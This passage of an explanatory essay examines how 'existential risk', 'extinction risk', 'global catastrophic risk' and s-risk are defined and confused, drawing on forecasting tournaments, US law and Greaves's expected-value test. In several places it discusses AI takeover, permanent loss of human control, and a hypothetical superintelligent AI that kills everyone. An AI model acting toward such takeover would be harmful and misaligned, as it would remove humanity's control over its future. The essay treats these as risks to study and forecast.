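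The value of the universe that is one-quarter suffering depends heavily on this weighting. If a unit of suffering cancels one unit of happiness, the universe is worth three-quarters minus one-quarter, or half as much as one filled with happiness. That is a serious loss, but it falls short of the near-total destruction in Ord's definition. If a unit of suffering cancels three units of happiness, the universe is worth nothing, and at any higher rate it is worse than an empty one. In the future with 10^35 happy individuals, by contrast, suffering would have to count billions of times as much as happiness before the loss was drastic.

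A reader asked MichaelA why one diagram treated a decision to lock in vast nonhuman suffering as an existential catastrophe. MichaelA replied that such a future was probably far from the best possible one, so locking it in would destroy humanity's potential. On that view, both "depends on values" entries in the table would probably become "yes". MichaelA also accepts that under a sufficiently suffering-focused ethics, anything short of almost eliminating suffering might count as an existential catastrophe, in which case the third diagram would be wrong.

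### Why the difference affects priorities

If humanity dies out, it can't go on to cause suffering across the galaxy, so preventing extinction keeps both s-risks and good futures possible. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering*, warns that measures against one risk may increase another. Disaster shelters, for example, might save humanity, but Daniel thought that, to a first approximation, they would do nothing to improve the survivors' future. Althaus and Gloor add that a society rebuilding after a disaster might have worse values than the present one.

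A measure can also reduce s-risk while doing little to prevent extinction. Daniel imagined a superintelligent AI that shuts itself down after 1,000 years. The shutdown would stop the AI from causing suffering for millions of years, but the AI would have plenty of time to kill everyone before then. Some work on AI safety and policy does reduce both risks.

Althaus and Gloor compare reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets for possible futures, where some tickets win a utopia and others bring suffering on an unprecedented scale. Whether the tickets are worth buying depends on how much happiness a person expects for each unit of suffering, and on how much happiness it would take to make up for that unit. Someone who expects 100 units of happiness for each unit of suffering should want more tickets if ten would be enough to make up for it, but not if it would take 1,000. Some prominent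 effective altruists told Althaus and Gloor that they expected a ratio of a million to one, which the pair thought was far too high.

Someone who cares only about reducing suffering can't be certain that human extinction would do so, because aliens might settle the same region of space. Tomasik gives an example in which human-run colonisation causes half a unit of suffering, while colonisation by aliens or by an AI indifferent to human values causes a full unit. If humans have a 50% chance of losing control of their own colonisation, the expected suffering is 0.75 units. Human colonisation would then cause less expected suffering than extinction only if the chance of aliens arriving in humanity's place were above 75%, which Tomasik finds hard to believe.

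Writers also disagree about how likely s-risks are. Daniel argued that they are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, since both depend on largely the same technology. DiGiovanni thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than human extinction, but that more work on them could still be valuable because so few people do it.

Tomasik would prefer that people who care most about suffering offer to support space settlement in return for stronger safeguards against suffering, rather than try to stop humanity from reaching space. Trying to stop it would probably fail and make enemies of people whose help they need.

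## How are the terms confused, and what difference does it make?

The most common mistake is to treat "existential risk" as another name for extinction risk. In a 2022 EA Forum thread, the original poster complained that people write "x-risk" when they mean extinction, perhaps because extinction risk has no short form. One participant replied that "x-risk" should keep meaning extinction risk, and that "doom" could cover the wider group of bad outcomes. The same person later realised that "x-risk" had been short for "existential risk" from the start, and added a correction: "I fell prey to the original confusion".

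In December 2022, Congress wrote the narrow reading into law with the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which orders a federal assessment of the worst dangers to civilisation. Its definitions are in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, where existential risk means "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" and global catastrophic risk means the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". A permanent world dictatorship is therefore an existential risk in Bostrom's sense, but at most a global catastrophic risk under the act.

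The act also defines a combined term, "global catastrophic and existential threats", which is broader than it sounds. It covers threats that may cause either significant harm to human civilisation or the "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure". The infrastructure failure need not be global, and US law defines critical infrastructure by its importance to the United States. Read literally, the term could cover a disaster confined to the American power grid, although the act's examples, such as nuclear war and asteroid impacts, are far larger.

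*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) goes beyond the narrow definition. It compares that definition with Bostrom's and with one from a United Nations office that includes "the irreversible end of development". It also points out that the meaning of "extinction" is disputed. Some researchers require the population to reach zero, while others draw the line at 5,000 survivors, and people disagree about whether humanity would still exist if everyone had uploaded their minds to computers. To allow for these disputes, the assessment counts harm to well-being and institutions as well as deaths.

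The narrow reading causes less trouble when a writer states it. A 2025 review of extinction research, published by Cambridge University Press, gives Bostrom's full definition, then limits the term to extinction for its own purposes and treats the two as interchangeable. This is clear to anyone who reads the introduction, but not to someone who sees a later sentence quoted elsewhere.

### Other mix-ups

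People also use "global catastrophic risk" when they mean something close to existential risk. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative describes its work as reducing "global catastrophic risks", which it has explained as dangers that could end in civilisation's collapse or in human extinction. This would exclude a pandemic that killed 300 million people but did not cause civilisation to collapse, even though the death toll would be 30 times that of Bostrom and Cirkovic's clear case. Jaime Yassif, writing for Open Philanthropy, defined a global catastrophic risk as one that could permanently undermine civilisation's long-term potential or threaten its survival, which is almost Ord's definition of an existential risk.

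Some writers also call global catastrophic risks existential. *Global Risk*, a Federation of American Scientists appeal for better government planning, says in one sentence that "global catastrophic risks" have caught the United States unprepared in recent years, and in the next calls pandemics and climate change "existential threats". Covid-19 probably killed more than 20 million people, enough for a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Cirkovic's standard, but it did not come close to ending humanity's future.

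In politics, "existential" often just means "extremely serious". Willis and colleagues mention that Lloyd Austin called climate change an existential risk when he was Secretary of Defense. They themselves consider 2°C of warming catastrophic for some regions but not for the world as a whole, and they put the chance of more than 4°C, which could be catastrophic globally, below 1%.

In everyday use, "existential risk" can refer to a threat to something other than humanity, such as a company. Wiktionary's first definition of the term is a risk that could destroy or permanently damage any entity. One of its quotations, from 2019, describes two crashes of the Boeing 737 Max as close to an existential risk in an industry that depends on the appearance of safety. Another, from 2020, is about Tesla's prospects in a recession. A chief executive who says that AI poses an existential risk may therefore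 mean a risk to the company rather than to humanity.

Other senses of "existential risk" make the field harder to study. For *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) searched a database of academic work for "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" and found 3,437 documents. They grouped the documents by shared references, then had to discard whole groups on other subjects, such as the existential risk a patient faces from an illness. After this and other filtering, 1,105 documents remained. "Global catastrophic risk" caused much less trouble, because hardly anyone outside the field uses it.

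### What the wording does to the numbers

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows how much a forecast can depend on which outcome people are asked about. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to estimate the chances of various disasters. The participants were either experts on the risks or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They worked through four stages, first alone and then in teams, and could win prizes for persuasive arguments. The organisers also rewarded them for predicting what the others would say, since nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100.

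The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these median estimates for disasters caused by AI:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
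| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Someone looking for a figure for "the risk from AI" this century could take anything from 0.38% to 12% from the same tournament. For 2100, changing the outcome from extinction to catastrophe multiplies the experts' estimate by four and the superforecasters' by almost six, a difference nearly as large as the gap between the two groups. Only about 30 AI experts answered, and all the forecasts predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the tournament, reports these same 2022 forecasts.

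The choice of outcome can also change which danger comes first. These are the superforecasters' medians for 2100, with the figures for disease taken from a separate survey after the tournament:

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Disease, natural or engineered | 1.8% | 0.012% |

Nuclear weapons are almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI is about five times as likely to cause extinction. On these figures, a government would start with nuclear weapons if it wanted to prevent mass death, but with AI if it cared only about extinction.

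Despite the tournament's name, neither question covered existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. Under the tournament's definitions, a peaceful takeover by a permanent dictatorship would be neither a catastrophe nor extinction. Some of the forecasters' reasons for low numbers apply only to extinction. Several teams argued that an AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places, and one noted that uncontacted tribes alone might number about 10,000, twice the tournament's cut-off for extinction. Even if those tribes survived an AI takeover, humanity could still permanently lose control of its future.

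Comparisons between forecasts often mix extinction with existential catastrophe. In Hadshar's write-up, the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction appears beside Ord's 10% for existential catastrophe from AI. A note explains that Ord's definition is broader and that his estimate runs to 2120. The different definitions, the extra 20 years and disagreement about the risk could all contribute to the gap, and we can't tell from the two numbers how much each contributes. The same row has a figure of 5.8% by 2070 from the Future Fund, a charity, which covers both extinction and a drastic loss of humanity's potential.

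A later project did ask about the broader outcome. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The worried group said 20% and the sceptics 0.12%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave the broader outcome a lower probability than the tournament's superforecasters had given extinction alone. For any one person that would be inconsistent, since extinction is part of the broader outcome. But the organisers had chosen the participants because they disagreed about AI, so the figures reflect who took part more than which outcome they were asked about.

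Other surveys combine the outcomes in a single question. Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers about the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or an equally bad outcome. In results published in 2024, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, depending on the wording. Readers can't tell from these answers how much of that chance respondents assigned to extinction.

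The format of a question can affect people's answers more than the term it uses. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noticed that the institute had also surveyed the public about extinction. When it asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples, the median answer fell from 5% to about one in 15 million. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters because they are more used to thinking about such probabilities, but the institute had not tested this in the tournament.

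### Is the broad concept precise enough?

Anyone who uses "existential risk" in the broad sense has to decide what humanity must lose and how much of it. Greaves considers three meanings of "potential", the first of which is the value of the best future that is still possible. Suppose a dictatorship takes over the world, with a 1% chance that someone will eventually overthrow it. The best possible future is still as good as before, so humanity has lost no potential in this sense, and the takeover would not be an existential catastrophe.

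The second meaning is expected value, which weights each possible future by its probability. Suppose the future was worth 100 units before the takeover. Now there is a 99% chance that the regime lasts and the future is worth 5, and a 1% chance that the regime falls and the future is worth 100. The expected value is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100, or about 6 units. The takeover has reduced the future's expected value by about 94%, so it counts.

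The third meaning is the expected value of the future if humanity always acts as well as it can. Greaves rejects this meaning on the grounds that people fear many of these catastrophes because they expect humanity to act badly.

That leaves expected value, and Greaves writes the test as an inequality. In simplified form, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(now) − E(C) > α × [E(now) − E(X)]

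Here E(now) is the expected value of the future before the event, E(C) is its expected value if C happens, and E(X) is its expected value if humanity dies out immediately but painlessly. The fraction α sets how large the loss must be. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable, and the choice can determine whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe. Suppose two futures are equally likely, one worth 100 and the other 20, and extinction is worth zero. The expected value is then 60. An event that locks in the worse future lowers it by 40, or two-thirds, so the event is an existential catastrophe at the 50% cut-off but not at 90%.

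This test judges an event by what people could expect beforehand, not by how things turn out, but "if C happens" is still ambiguous. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that has secretly used AI to make itself impossible to overthrow. Its subjects go on hoping for years, then discover the truth, and their expected future becomes much worse. If the test depends on what people would believe after learning of an event, the discovery is itself an existential catastrophe. Greaves would rather say that the takeover was the catastrophe and the discovery revealed it, and therefore prefers a test that counts only the changes an event would cause.

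Greaves also adds the word "permanent". Without it, the definition could include a case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all, even if life returns to normal by 2200. Under her definition, that case is an s-risk but not an existential risk.

Whether extinction is always an existential catastrophe depends on the definition. In the 2022 thread, the original poster described an event that killed everyone when survival would have led to an even worse future. Another participant counted this as both an extinction event and an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's wording supports that answer, because under it any premature extinction qualifies. Under a definition based on expected value, the event might not qualify, since humanity would have lost nothing worth having. Greaves acknowledges that using extinction as the benchmark works only if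 extinction would be enormously bad, which some philosophers dispute.

### Assumptions about recovery

Arepo (2022) makes a different complaint in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, which is that the vocabulary of longtermism settles questions that researchers should leave open. Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future should be a major moral priority. Under the usual definitions, a civilisation that lived happily on Earth until the sun died, but never settled space, could have suffered an existential catastrophe without anyone noticing. Arepo thinks these definitions mix up how long civilisation lasts with how good life in it is, and would ask about the two separately.

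Arepo also questions the line between recoverable and unrecoverable disasters. Ord expects even a lasting dystopia to end eventually. Arepo thinks such a dystopia would be so bad because humanity would probably die out on Earth before settling other planets, which makes most "unrecoverable" states a form of early extinction. Smaller setbacks also affect the chance of reaching space. In Arepo's proposed model, even the 2008 financial crisis slightly raised the risk of early extinction, so disasters differ only in degree.

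This argument works best for people who think most of the future's value lies in vast numbers of lives beyond Earth. Someone who cares more about how well people live could regard a million years of dictatorship as a terrible loss in itself. Arepo also accepts that the argument does not cover a regime that rules the universe until its end.

The point about the word "recovery" is harder to answer. Arepo found that writers use it to mean rebuilding industry, regaining modern technology, or restarting a space programme capable of settling other worlds. Survivors might rebuild industry but never restart such a space programme, so two experts could agree that humanity would "recover" from a nuclear war and still expect very different futures. Arepo would instead ask how likely civilisation is to reach other stars, allowing for the possibility that it collapses several more times first.

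The term "global catastrophe" also carries the assumption that larger disasters do more lasting damage, because it sorts events by deaths or financial losses. That is clearly true of extinction, but Arepo thinks nobody has shown that an event with 10 million deaths is more likely to harm the distant future than one with 10,000.

In the comments, a reader called Fai objected that the word "humanity" encourages people to forget about animals. Another reader, Pablo, pointed to Ord's caveat about other animals. Fai replied that many people never see such caveats and that some who do may forget them.

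### Proposed remedies

The opening post in the 2022 thread suggested abbreviating extinction risk as "e-risk", "d-risk" (for death or disappearance) or "a-risk" (for annihilation). The author acknowledged that "existential" also begins with an "e". One participant answered that new abbreviations make a subject harder for outsiders to follow. Another thought that existential risk already covered extinction, so a separate name would mostly be an attempt to draw more attention to it. The author replied that a clear name might just as easily help people give extinction less attention.

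The participant who had confused the terms proposed keeping "x-risk" for extinction and using "ex-risk" for the broad concept. The change would match what many newcomers already assume. It would also make years of existing writing misleading, because the meaning of "x-risk" would depend on when an article was written.

A third suggestion is to avoid "existential risk" outside specialist circles. One forum commenter argued that Bostrom's precise meaning confuses a general audience more than it helps, and that it is usually better to name the outcome, such as human extinction or an AI takeover. *Why say ‘longtermism’ and not just ‘extinction risk’?* similarly recommends "extinction risk" for public discussion, though as a replacement for "longtermism".

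The blogger Scott Alexander takes the opposite view in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*. He prefers "existential risk" when talking to non-philosophers because it points straight to a problem they care about, which is that "you and everyone you know might die". But this explanation fits extinction, not a dictatorship that leaves everyone alive. The phrase is persuasive here partly because listeners take it to mean extinction.

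Naming the outcome in full avoids that problem, but researchers still need a general term that covers both extinction and permanent losses that leave people alive. Greaves adds that even people who doubt that extinction would be bad can use the broad concept, since they are likely to see a permanent totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe. Analysts also need the concept to compare policies. For example, a world government with total surveillance might make engineered pandemics less likely but permanent dictatorship more likely, and an analyst who counted only extinction would overlook the greater risk of dictatorship.

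Forecasters can keep the broad concept and still ask precise questions about its parts. One reader of the tournament's AI results wanted future contests to ask separately about a takeover by dictators, a dystopia created by AI, and a permanent loss of human control. The reader wanted the last question to ask when people would lose control, because by the time the harm was visible it might be too late to prevent.
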